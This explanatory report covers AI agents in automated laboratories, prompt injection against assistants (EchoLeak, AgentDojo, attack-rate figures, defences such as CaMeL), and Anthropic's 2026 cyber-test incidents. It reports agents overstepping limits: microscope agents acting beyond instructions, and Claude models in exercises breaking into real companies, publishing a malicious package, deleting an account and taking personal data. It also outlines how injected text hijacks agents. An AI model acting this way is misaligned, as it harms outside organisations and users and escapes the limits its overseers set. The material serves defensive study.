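Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, described Coscientist, an early agent that joined GPT-4 to laboratory equipment. GPT-4 acted as a planner, and its prompt gave it four commands:

| Command | What the harness did with it |
|---|---|
| GOOGLE | Had a second language model search the web and return an answer |
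| DOCUMENTATION | Found and summarised the relevant parts of an instrument's manual |
| PYTHON | Ran calculations in an isolated container |
| EXPERIMENT | Sent code to the instruments, or wrote out a procedure for a person to follow |

The harness added the result of each command to GPT-4's input, as in ReAct. Access to manuals let the model use equipment that was not covered in its training data, such as a heating and shaking device released after that data ended. Coscientist's first program for the device used the wrong function name. The agent then consulted the manual and corrected the program, and the robot ran it successfully.

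Boiko and colleagues tried the system on six tasks, only some of which involved physical work:

| Task | Result | Physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Plan how to make seven known compounds | Top marks in every trial for four of them, aspirin included | None |
| Search instrument documentation | Found the right functions | None |
| Run a remote "cloud laboratory" | Wrote working code to analyse a caffeine sample | One analysis |
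| Control a pipetting robot | Drew coloured patterns on a plate of small wells | Moving dyes |
| Combine several instruments and sources of data | Located three dyes, and ran two well-known types of reaction that gave the expected products | Mixing, heating and measuring |
| Improve a reaction using earlier results | Chose better conditions than a standard algorithm | None |

People carried plates between instruments by hand but, according to Boiko and colleagues, made no decisions during the two reactions. In the dye test, however, the agent needed a hint to consider how different colours absorb light.

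The last task is easy to mistake for a robot improving a reaction by trial and error. In fact, the researchers used two published datasets in which other chemists had already measured the yield for every combination of conditions. GPT-4 proposed a combination, the harness looked up the yield, and the model had up to 20 turns. The score for each turn was:

A = (yield − average yield) / (highest yield − average yield)

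A random choice scores 0 on average, and the best possible choice scores 1. GPT-4 scored higher than Bayesian optimisation, a method that fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next test. Boiko and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-4 had seen the datasets in training, although its poor first guesses are evidence against this.

Unlike a lookup table, an instrument can return a bad measurement. In the caffeine analysis, the equipment injected an air bubble along with the sample. The agent's code was valid and the laboratory ran it, so a harness that checked only for code errors would have missed the problem.

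### Answering questions about microscopy and doing it

Coscientist's few demonstrations showed that such a system could work, but not how often it would. Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) measured this on a real instrument in *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*. An atomic force microscope scans a surface with a very fine tip on a flexible arm, called a cantilever, and builds an image from the arm's movements. Their system, AILA, has a planner that passes work to two agents, one that operates the microscope and one that analyses its data.

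The benchmark, AFMBench, has 100 tasks, and each model attempted every task three times. Some tasks required changing one setting, while others required taking an image and calculating a property of the surface, such as its roughness. Researchers checked the logs and the microscope's software by hand and gave half marks for partly correct results.

GPT-4o had the highest success rate, at 65 per cent, and GPT-3.5 scored 32.8 per cent. GPT-4o succeeded at 88.3 per cent of tasks that needed only the instrument's documentation, but at 23.3 per cent of those that required it to combine the documentation with image analysis. Its most common error was faulty code, which affected 21.7 per cent of all attempts.

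Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse than GPT-4o at operating the microscope, although it had outperformed other models on materials science questions in earlier tests. It gave the work to the wrong agent in 28.3 per cent of its attempts. Mandal and colleagues conclude that knowledge of a field does not translate into the ability to do experiments. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that a good score on questions does not guarantee that ability. Claude's main error was in choosing between AILA's agents, not in microscopy, and a different harness might not have required that choice. The researchers got consistent results when they reran Claude with tools connected through MCP, so the particular software framework was probably not to blame. All four models in the study are now old.

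### "Sleepwalking"

Some agents did more than the user had asked. In one run, the instruction was only to change the cantilever, but GPT-4o also moved the tip in ways that could have damaged it. In another, the user asked for an image and a friction measurement, and the agent carried out other actions too. Mandal and colleagues call this "sleepwalking". They suggest that the model may act on memorized information instead of the instructions, but they did not test that explanation.

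GPT-4o failed to follow instructions in 5.7 per cent of its attempts. Its final answer was sometimes still correct, so scoring only the answer would miss some of these failures.

To limit the damage, the researchers divided the microscope's functions into general operations, such as choosing an area to scan, and critical ones, such as aligning the laser or changing the factory calibration. They left the critical operations to trained people, gave AILA documentation only for the general ones, and instructed it in its prompt to write code only from that documentation. These measures did not disable the critical commands. AILA's code tool runs Python programs that the model writes, so the safeguard would fail if the model had learned a critical command in training or guessed it. The researchers decided against having a person review risky actions because waiting for approval would slow the laboratory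 down.

### Thirty-six thousand mixtures

The largest experiment of this kind in 2026 used a much narrower connection. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5 to a laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) announced the result in February. Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins with the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. It requires many ingredients, and GPT-5's task was to find a mixture that produced a standard test protein as cheaply as possible.

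GPT-5 designed each plate by filling in a structured description, usually with 78 mixtures and four copies of each. A program checked the description against the available ingredients, the permitted volumes and the required controls. Ginkgo's software then turned valid designs into instructions for the machines, using protocols that Ginkgo's staff had written, so GPT-5 never controlled a robot directly. The harness returned the measurements to GPT-5, which wrote notes on them and designed the next plates.

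In six months, the laboratory tested 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates. The cheapest mixture produced the protein for $422 per gram, 40 per cent below the previous best of $698, and gave 27 per cent more protein per litre.

GPT-5 did not produce the whole saving. The $698 comes from another group's published figures, not from a repeat of its recipe at Ginkgo. The cost per litre fell by $393, from $1,676 to about $1,283 ($422 per gram × 3.04 grams), and the higher yield accounts for the rest of the fall in cost per gram. The bacterial extract and the DNA made up more than 90 per cent of the earlier cost, so even free supplies of everything else would have saved less than $168 per litre. Most of the $393 must therefore have come from using less extract and DNA. Ginkgo's standard procedure fixed the amounts of both, at lower levels than in the earlier recipe. GPT-5 varied the other ingredients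 and found mixtures that gave more protein under those conditions, which was still a useful result.

People also improved the process. When GPT-5's notes showed large differences between supposedly identical samples, Ginkgo's staff changed some of the stock solutions, and the typical variation fell to 17 per cent. They also bought ingredients the model had suggested. After the third of six rounds, they changed the DNA and how they prepared the extract, and gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. Results then improved sharply, but nobody can tell which change was responsible.

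The checking program helped keep errors rare. In the main six rounds, only two of the 480 plates that the laboratory ran had serious design faults. One exceeded the permitted volume, and a unit conversion error left the other with only two sugars in its test wells. Some of GPT-5's designs failed the checks, so the team generated twice as many as it needed.

A second project tested fewer reactions but confirmed its main finding more directly. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, working with the company Molecule.one, proposed an additive for a reaction used to make drug-like molecules. Across 10,080 reactions, the average yield rose from 16.6 to 25.2 per cent under the improved conditions. Chemists then repeated the reaction by hand on a larger scale with 14 representative pairs of starting materials, and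 11 gave higher yields.

Chemists played a larger role than the term "AI chemist" suggests. The system generated and ranked thousands of proposals, and chemists chose four of the highest-ranked for testing. They also prepared materials and corrected details of the plans, most importantly the choice of solvent. One of the four proposals was wrong.

Neither result shows how a language model compares with a conventional algorithm. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) reports a small comparison that changed only the method for choosing the next experiment. The task was to mix dyes to match a target colour, and each run had 48 rounds without human help. The language model needed fewer rounds than Bayesian optimisation, but six runs of a simple task are weak evidence about harder problems.

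### A common driver for instruments

Ginkgo already had software that could control all its machines. Most laboratories have equipment from several manufacturers, each with its own program, and connecting the equipment can take weeks or months. The Model Hardware Standard (MHS) is Anthropic's attempt to reduce that work. The company released it as a research preview on 27 August 2026, according to Forlini (2026), and plans to make it open source.

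Each device gets a driver, software that translates between the device and the computer. The driver makes the device discoverable and offers simple commands to read a value or change a setting. The device's owner can add plain-language notes about things that code may not reveal, such as the weight of a robot arm. The driver uses these notes to produce a reference file for the agent. According to Anthropic, the file covers what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits will be enforced.

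For a laboratory heater, the information might look like this (the format is invented):

```
{"device": "heater-2",
 "read": ["temperature"],
 "write": ["target_temperature"],
 "notes": "Stays hot for 20 minutes after shutdown.",
 "limits": {"target_temperature": "4 to 70 C"}}
```

The agent could then send commands such as these:

```
read("heater-2", "temperature")
write("heater-2", "target_temperature", 37)
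```

A model can operate laboratory instruments through MCP, by typing commands, or by writing a program. Programs suit long jobs and jobs that move too fast for the model to reason about each step. In one test, Claude adjusted a laser, checked the effect through a camera, and repeated this until it learned how the equipment responded. It then wrote a script that could align the laser with a single command and no further reasoning from the model.

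How well the limits work depends on which component enforces them, and Anthropic's announcement does not specify this. If the 70-degree limit exists only in the file that the model reads, it is no stronger than a spending limit in a prompt. A driver that rejects any higher setting would stop a mistaken command, provided the agent had no other way to reach the heater. A cut-out switch in the heater would work even if the driver had a fault. Even with limits on each device, a robot arm and a pipetting machine could each receive a permitted command and still collide, so something has to check their movements together.

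Anthropic's partners used early versions of MHS for a range of work. At Carnegie Mellon University, an agent co-ordinated instruments on three computers with incompatible software, and a type of drug-testing experiment ran about three times as fast as before. At QuEra, which builds quantum computers, an agent developed a controller that restores a laser to the right frequency 99.3 per cent of the time without human help.

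These examples show that one standard can connect very different machines, but they don't establish how reliable the agents are. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts the 99.3 per cent figure is based on, and the figure is for the finished controller, not for a model making a new decision each time. The threefold gain could have come from the standard, the agent or automation in general. Zhu and Cai treat company previews as good evidence that a system exists and of how it is meant to work, but note that these often lack complete counts and independent replication.

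Claude can mistake a physical problem for a software bug. It did so at the biotechnology company Genentech, one of the partners, when foaming protein samples caused errors. Researchers had to guide it to recognise that the problem was physical.

### Bad readings, worn parts and spent samples

Foam and air bubbles can give an agent a false observation even when every instrument has worked as instructed, and the agent may then choose its next experiment based on that error. It can sometimes catch the fault. During an automated attempt to change how water spreads on a surface, the system in *La Agente Óptima* (2026) identified and corrected a measurement failure. It improved the result but finished just outside its target. The system uses ordinary software for repetitive steps and the language model only when progress requires interpretation or a change of plan.

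Feedback is also slow. A mail server can reject a bad address at once, but Ginkgo's reactions usually ran for 20 hours before anyone could measure the protein. When the laboratory was busy, some ran for up to 30 hours, so those experiments differed slightly from the ones GPT-5 had designed. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts this with mathematics, where a program can often check a candidate solution immediately and at almost no cost. In biomedical research, each test is slow and expensive and settles only part of the question.

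Practice uses up equipment as well. AILA tuned the microscope's settings by taking 45 images, and Mandal and colleagues kept the number down because too much scanning wears the tip. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) includes such costs in a formula for choosing the next experiment. In simplified form, the agent should pick the experiment a with the highest value of:

usefulness(a) + η × information(a) − λ × cost(a) − κ × risk(a)

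The first two terms are what the experiment is expected to achieve and what it is expected to reveal. The weights η, λ and κ set how much information, cost and risk count. In a virtual machine that researchers can reset, as in OSWorld, cost and risk are close to zero, so an agent loses little if an action fails. They are higher in a laboratory, so the agent needs to know when, for example, the tip is worn or only one sample remains.

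*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that an incorrect command can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a safety hazard. Agents that write code benefit greatly from being able to recover after an error, but no snapshot can restore a used sample or a broken tip. Recovery in the laboratory may require starting again with new materials, which may not be available.

This is a good reason to treat reading and acting differently. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and Katzenburg, 2026) describes an agent that chose measurements and interpreted the data within limits that people set. Operations that changed the state of the laboratory needed authorization and validation. Chemists confirmed the agent's readings and its identification of failed experiments. The division isn't perfect, since some measurements also use up material or wear out a part.

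### The A-Lab correction

Conclusions drawn from an automated experiment may be wrong even when the instruments work. The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory in California that makes inorganic powders. It uses specialised machine-learning models and a planning algorithm, not a general language-model agent, but it faces the same problem of interpreting results. In November 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 "novel" compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Other scientists questioned whether the measurements clearly identified the compounds and whether the compounds were new.

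The robots mixed and heated powders, then measured how each product scattered X-rays. Machine-learning models compared the resulting pattern with those expected from known and predicted structures. Two substances can produce similar patterns, so a match does not always prove which one is present. A false match would also end the search too early, because the A-Lab stops trying new recipes for a compound once its software reports that the compound makes up most of the sample.

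In January 2026, more than two years after publication, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) revised the results in *Author Correction*. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes among 57 targets. After re-examining the X-ray patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 and judged the other four inconclusive. They explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

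The correction upheld 90 per cent of the remaining successes, so it does not show that the A-Lab failed. The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), still reports 353 experiments in 17 days. But those experiments could not establish that a compound was new to science, which depends on what others have already made. Identifying the compounds took further analysis, and the four doubtful cases need evidence beyond the X-ray patterns. A faster laboratory produces more results that need these checks.

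## EchoLeak: when material an agent reads gives it instructions

The air bubble in Coscientist's caffeine sample gave the agent a false reading by accident. The emails and web pages an agent reads can also mislead it, and sometimes people write them to do so. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed such a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. An outsider could make Copilot reveal private company data by sending an employee one email, which the employee didn't have to open.

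### What happened in Copilot

Aim named the flaw EchoLeak. Its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10 (*CVE-2025-32711*, 2025).

The email contained instructions meant for Copilot. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, they took effect when the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question that the email seemed relevant to. Copilot searched, found the email and followed its instructions. Aim called this a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to click on anything in the email, although they did have to use Copilot.

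The attack could reach anything in the model's context. In *EchoLeak*, Aim Labs lists the whole chat history, any files Copilot had fetched, and details such as the user's and organisation's names. The United Nations University (UNU) points out that Copilot can fetch emails, shared files and Teams conversations, so the fetched material could include a company's most sensitive documents.

There is no sign that anyone used the flaw to steal data. Microsoft said it had affected no customers. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, made three days after the disclosure, that recorded no exploitation. Microsoft runs the service, so it is in the best position to know, but outsiders can't check its records.

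Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, but the fix took about five months. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Aim told Microsoft about the flaw in January, Microsoft first tried to fix it in April, and Microsoft found related problems in May. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, said part of the delay came from having to involve the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them.

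Aim Labs considers EchoLeak the first attack of its kind on a widely used AI product. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The two descriptions are compatible, because Aim claims that earlier attacks needed the user to direct a chatbot to a malicious page, or could extract only limited data.

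Copilot could leak data without a tool for sending email or running programs. It searched the company's documents and displayed an answer, which in Stein's categories is mostly perception. But software that displays an answer may also contact an outside website, for example to load a picture, and that request can carry data. An assistant that seems only to read and write can therefore send information out through a channel nobody thought of as a tool.

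### Instructions and data in one stream

When the shop's email agent handles a message, its harness combines the manager's instructions, the tool descriptions and the customer's email into a single sequence of tokens, and the model generates its next action from all of it. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) explains that the problem arises because models follow written instructions, which makes them useful, but can't reliably distinguish between instructions from different sources. Connecting a model to a mailbox therefore lets anyone who knows the address write part of the model's input.

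Developers mark which parts of the input come from the user and which come from a tool, and they train models to treat the two differently. But the marks are also tokens, and no separate program enforces the distinction. It depends on the model's learned tendency to respond to the marks, which holds most of the time.

Willison named the problem "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack on websites that paste a visitor's text into a database command. The attacker types something that the database treats as part of the command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, but language models have no equivalent separation. Willison also distinguishes prompt injection, in which a stranger gets the model to act against its user, from "jailbreaking", in which users persuade a model to break its developer's rules.

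A customer who emails the shop "please deliver to my office instead" is giving an instruction that the manager probably wants the agent to carry out, so a rule to ignore every instruction in an email would not help. But the agent should refuse a customer who asks for someone else's address. Whether the agent should comply depends on what the sender is entitled to ask for, which the wording alone may not reveal.

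### Three conditions for a leak

To steal data, an attacker needs all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out. The table shows what happens when one is missing:

| Private data | Untrusted text | Way out | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Have the agent send private data to them |
| No | Yes | Yes | Influence the agent, but it has nothing private to send |
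| Yes | No | Yes | Nothing, because their text never reaches the agent |
| Yes | Yes | No | Influence the agent, but the data stays inside |

Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, even if the model would obey every instruction it reads, so the scheme is useful to people who can't judge how well a model resists attacks. But it's easy to combine all three by accident. Willison describes an MCP server for the code-sharing site GitHub that supplied all three through one connection, because it could read strangers' public comments, open private code and publish changes.

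The three conditions cover only data theft. An agent that reads customers' messages and has a refund tool can pay a fraudster without disclosing anything. Stein cites cases in which criminals manipulated agents into leaking sensitive information or transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Agents can also cause harm when nobody is attacking them.

### AgentDojo: protection and usefulness

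An agent that refuses every request is safe from prompt injection, so a test has to measure usefulness as well as protection. AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, measures both. It contains 97 realistic tasks in four simulated settings: an office, a workplace chat, a bank and a travel service. In the bank, for instance, the agent may have to pay a bill that the user has saved as a file.

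The researchers also wrote goals for an attacker, such as sending money to the attacker's account, and combined them with the users' tasks to make 629 security tests. In each test, something that a tool returns, such as the text of the bill, contains the attacker's instructions. A program then inspects the simulated accounts to measure utility and attack success. Utility is the share of users' tasks that the agent completed, with or without an attack under way. Attack success is the share of security tests in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

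An agent built on GPT-4o completed 69 per cent of the tasks when there was no attack, and the main attack succeeded about half the time. GPT-4o is now an old model, so these figures are dated, but the two measures are still a good way to compare defences. Newer benchmarks such as *AgentRedBench* (2026) apply similar tests to agents connected to commercial business software.

### Attack rates in 2026

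Recent models resist these attacks far better in some settings than in others. The table gives the chance that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts, except in the last row, which counts separate attempts:

| Model and setting | Attempts | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 1 | 4.7 |
| | 10 | 33.6 |
| | 100 | 63.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0 |
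| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 1 | 17.8 |
| | 200 | 78.6 |
| The same, with added safeguards | 200 | 57.1 |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, coding in "auto mode" | 720 | 0 |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from a late-2025 test by the security firm Gray Swan, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Some competing models had attack success rates as high as 92 per cent. The Opus 4.6 figures are from Anthropic's system card of February 2026, as VentureBeat reports them. The last row is from July 2026. Because the tests used different attacks, the table can't show how fast models are improving.

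A low rate for a single attempt can give false comfort, since sending another email costs an attacker almost nothing. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be:

1 − 0.953¹⁰ ≈ 38 per cent after 10 attempts

1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99 per cent after 100 attempts

The measured figures, 33.6 and 63 per cent, are lower. This is probably because the model resists some attacks every time and is vulnerable to others, so repetition helps an attacker less than the formula predicts. 63 per cent is still a poor result for a company that receives thousands of emails a day.

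Zhu and Cai note that prompt injection can redirect an agent's mouse and keyboard. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, but when the model, with the same weights, operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded nearly one time in five. A figure for a model's resistance to prompt injection therefore means little without the setting and the number of attempts.

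According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 rarely failed in OpenAI's tests when attackers addressed it directly in a chat, but failed more often when their text came through tools and outside content. EchoLeak used the second route.

The most encouraging result is the zero in the last row. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic commissioned, tested the newest models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of 720 attempts succeeded, according to a result Willison quotes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. If the attempts were independent, this is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4 per cent (3 ÷ 720, a standard approximation for 95 per cent confidence), and that limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. In September, Anthropic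 described the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external prompt-injection benchmark.

### Training the model and filtering its input

Developers can train a model to disregard instructions that don't come from its principal. This needs no extra software and leaves the agent's tools in place. Opus 4.6 resisted attacks effectively in the coding test without added safeguards, but its result in the screen-based test shows that this resistance may not carry over to other settings. Attack rates also don't measure excessive caution, so a model that ignored the customer's new delivery address would score as well as one that recognised the request as legitimate.

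A filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that looks for hidden instructions before the agent reads the text. In AgentDojo, one filter reduced attack success against the GPT-4o agent to about 8 per cent. It also blocked so much harmless text that the agent completed only about 41 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 69 per cent without the filter. Later safeguards may be more precise, but attackers still had a 57.1 per cent chance of getting past those around Opus 4.6 within 200 attempts.

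Microsoft had a prompt injection filter when Aim Labs found EchoLeak, but the email got past it. In response, Aim Labs developed its own filter, which it offers to customers. Willison is suspicious of such products because vendors typically promise that they will catch about 95 per cent of attacks, which would be inadequate in web security. An attacker who makes 20 independent attempts against a 95 per cent filter has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64).

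### Limiting what the agent can do

A more dependable approach is to assume that some attacks will succeed and limit what they can achieve. In AgentDojo's version, the model chooses the tools it needs before it reads any outside text, and the harness then withholds the others. This cut the attack success rate to about 7 per cent without reducing the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. But in 17 per cent of the security tests, the tools the user's task required were enough to carry out the attack. The same would often be true of the shop's agent, because it has to send email to do its job.

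In June 2026 OpenAI began to offer Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT, which restricts the network requests that could carry private data to an attacker. Willison likes this approach because ordinary software enforces the restriction, so an attacker can't lift it by manipulating the model. OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT can still read malicious text in this mode, and that such text may still make an answer wrong. Its head of security, Dane Stuckey, recommends the mode for people at higher risk, because it removes some functions that others would miss.

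It's hard to find every route by which data can leave, though. A rule in Claude's chat application limited its page-fetching tool to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned. In July 2026, Willison reported that Ayush Paul had found an exception for links on pages the tool had already opened. Paul used it to extract a user's name, home city and employer, and Anthropic then removed the exception. Two months earlier, researchers had found that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. Opening such a message could send data to an outside website, even though letting an agent message its own user looks safe.

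A harness can also ask a person to approve risky actions, but people are poor at spotting the dangerous ones. In a study published by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent that, partway through, asked for permission to run one clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent refused. Anthropic calculated that auto mode, in which software makes these decisions instead of the user, would have blocked 89 per cent of the commands. The study measured whether people notice dangerous commands in general, so it doesn't give a success rate for prompt injection.

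### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Researchers have also designed agents in which outside text can supply information but can't determine what they do next. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025. It uses two models. The first sees the user's request but none of the outside text, and writes a program that sets out every step. The second reads the outside text and extracts what the program needs, such as a date or an address, but can't use tools.

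A third component, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every tool call against a set of rules. Suppose the manager asks the agent to send a customer the tracking number for order 4417. The first model's program looks up the order, takes the customer's address from the shop's records and sends the number there. If the customer's email contains an instruction to send all the shop's orders to a stranger, the second model may repeat that instruction in its output, but the program has no step that carries it out.

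On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84 per cent for the same kind of agent without the protection. The drop of seven percentage points is modest, but an agent can plan most of AgentDojo's tasks in advance. When the manager asks the agent to "deal with whatever is in the inbox", what it has to do depends on the emails, so a program written before it reads them can't cover much. Someone also has to write the rules for each tool.

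The guarantee covers the agent's actions but not the truth of what it reads. If a customer falsely writes that a parcel never arrived, the second model will correctly extract the claim, and a program that issues refunds for missing parcels will refund the customer, as a human employee who believed the lie might.

### Whether the problem can be solved

Anthropic's staff have come close to saying that this problem is solved for coding agents. Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, said in summer 2026 that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack", and a colleague, Thariq Shihipar, suggested that its article on the results should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans.

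Willison would like to see more independent confirmation. One worry is an attack that looks like normal work. Honest software projects often tell programmers to install another program before running the tests, and a malicious project can give the same instruction for a program that steals data. An agent that installed it would be following a plausible instruction for a task its user requested. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could reliably prevent this.

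Fixed tests can also make a defence look stronger than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, adapting their methods to each one. They got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although most had let through almost no attacks in their original tests. Those defences are older than the models in the July test, so the result doesn't refute Anthropic's figure. But the 720 failed attempts are weaker evidence than they appear unless the attackers could study the defence and keep trying.

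The disagreement is partly about what would count as a solution. The Economist has compared AI developers with Victorian engineers, who built bridges stronger than necessary because they could not trust the quality of their iron. On this view, several imperfect defences together may be good enough. Willison objects that an attacker, unlike a load on a bridge, will search for the one weakness in a hundred. His objection is strong when attempts take little effort and a single success does great harm, as with a company's confidential files. It is weaker when an agent can lose only a few pounds per attack and its owner will notice the loss.

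Gruss argues that a lasting fix requires a redesign that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data, either inside the model or in the software around it. CaMeL shows that the surrounding software can do this for some tasks. No one has shown that a model reading everything in one stream can always separate the two. Microsoft has since fixed another Copilot flaw that could disclose information, CVE-2026-42824, which it also classified as command injection.

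Willison's response is to run agents without access to data or tools that could do serious harm, for instance by giving a coding agent passwords only for test accounts with strict spending limits. That suits a programmer who can work on copies, but the shop's agent can't answer a customer's question about order 4417 from a copy with invented orders. The manager has to give it at least that customer's real record and a way to reply.

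## Anthropic's 2026 cybersecurity tests: exercises that reached real systems

Willison's advice to give agents only test accounts works if the test environment is isolated. In four sets of cybersecurity tests that Anthropic ran in 2026, the prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines online. Claude models then broke into the systems of real organisations while trying to complete fictional exercises. The false statement came from the people running the tests, who thought it was true, and no prompt injection was involved.

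### Three incidents in six runs

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, which security specialists also use for practice. The model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine on the network to find hidden information, called the flag. Anthropic uses such tests before a model's release to learn what the model can do, so it runs them without the safeguards that block this kind of work in its public products. An outside company, Irregular, built the environments.

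Anthropic began to review its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that several OpenAI models had gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company examined 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. The report doesn't give the number of runs that had a working connection, so the chance that a connected model will break into something can't be calculated from these figures.

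In one incident, the fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company. After failing to get what it needed from the intended target, Claude Opus 4.7 found the real company online and attacked it in four separate runs. It gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the most aggressive run, it also downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories and deleted a user's account.

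Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. The package was online for less than an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that routinely check new packages. The model used login details from one of these systems to enter the company's live database. Earlier in the run, it had tried and failed to get money for a phone number it needed to open an account.

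The third incident involved an unreleased research model. The test environment shut down the model's target after 24 hours, as configured, and the model looked for the flag elsewhere. It scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. By 30 July Anthropic had made contact with two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Each model was trying to break into a computer and find the flag, as the exercise required. On a closed network, the worst outcome would have been a failed test. The open connection made the same behaviour an intrusion, and the models' instructions had given them false information about that connection from the start.

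### A fourth incident and a broken exit

The July review had missed some records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, disclosed a fourth incident, which took place in January. Staff found it in August while collecting material for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of its work. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

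In the January run, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task with a command meant for that purpose, but an error in the harness made the command fail. The model tried to give up seven more times. It also entered an outside organisation's machine, changed the machine's settings and read one person's personal information. The run ended only when the model used up its token budget.

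A later experiment suggests that a working way to end the task would have helped. The researchers restarted the research model from chosen points in the record of its run, with an added instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When they restarted it at the point where it found its target gone, it ended the task within four turns every time. When they restarted it later, after it had begun to reason about whether the internet was real, it ended the task within ten turns only 40 per cent of the time.

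### One continued, one reasoned its way back, one stopped

The three models in the July report responded differently as signs accumulated that their targets were real:

| Model | How its reasoning described the targets | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | Continued the attack |
| Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | Noted that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, then concluded that it was simulated |
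| Research model | Part of a sealed copy of the internet | Recognised a real company and stopped |

Mythos 5 treated even the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was staged. When the security companies' scanners installed its package, its reasoning described them as scripted actors in the exercise.

The research model was the newest of the three, and in July Anthropic wrote that the pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better. It also warned that this was not a controlled comparison. The models had different exercises, targets and evidence. Opus 4.7 had found a company whose name matched its target, which made the mistake easier, while the research model came across an unrelated company. Two of the models are represented by a single run each. Anthropic also selected these runs because they had caused harm, which excludes any run where a model noticed the connection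 to real systems early and left it alone.

The replays also weaken the favourable reading. When the researchers restarted the research model from the point where it had recognised the real company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions about 43 per cent of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰ ≈ 0.43). If its decisions were closely correlated, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

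The researchers also used replays to put several models in the same situation. At the point where the research model first turned to its target's neighbours on the network, two older models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, declined to proceed about 85 per cent of the time. The research model and the newer Opus 5 almost never declined. This result does not support the idea that newer models always stop sooner, though each replay began with a long record of another model's actions, which may have influenced the outcome.

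### Evidence that the target is real, and evidence that it is off limits

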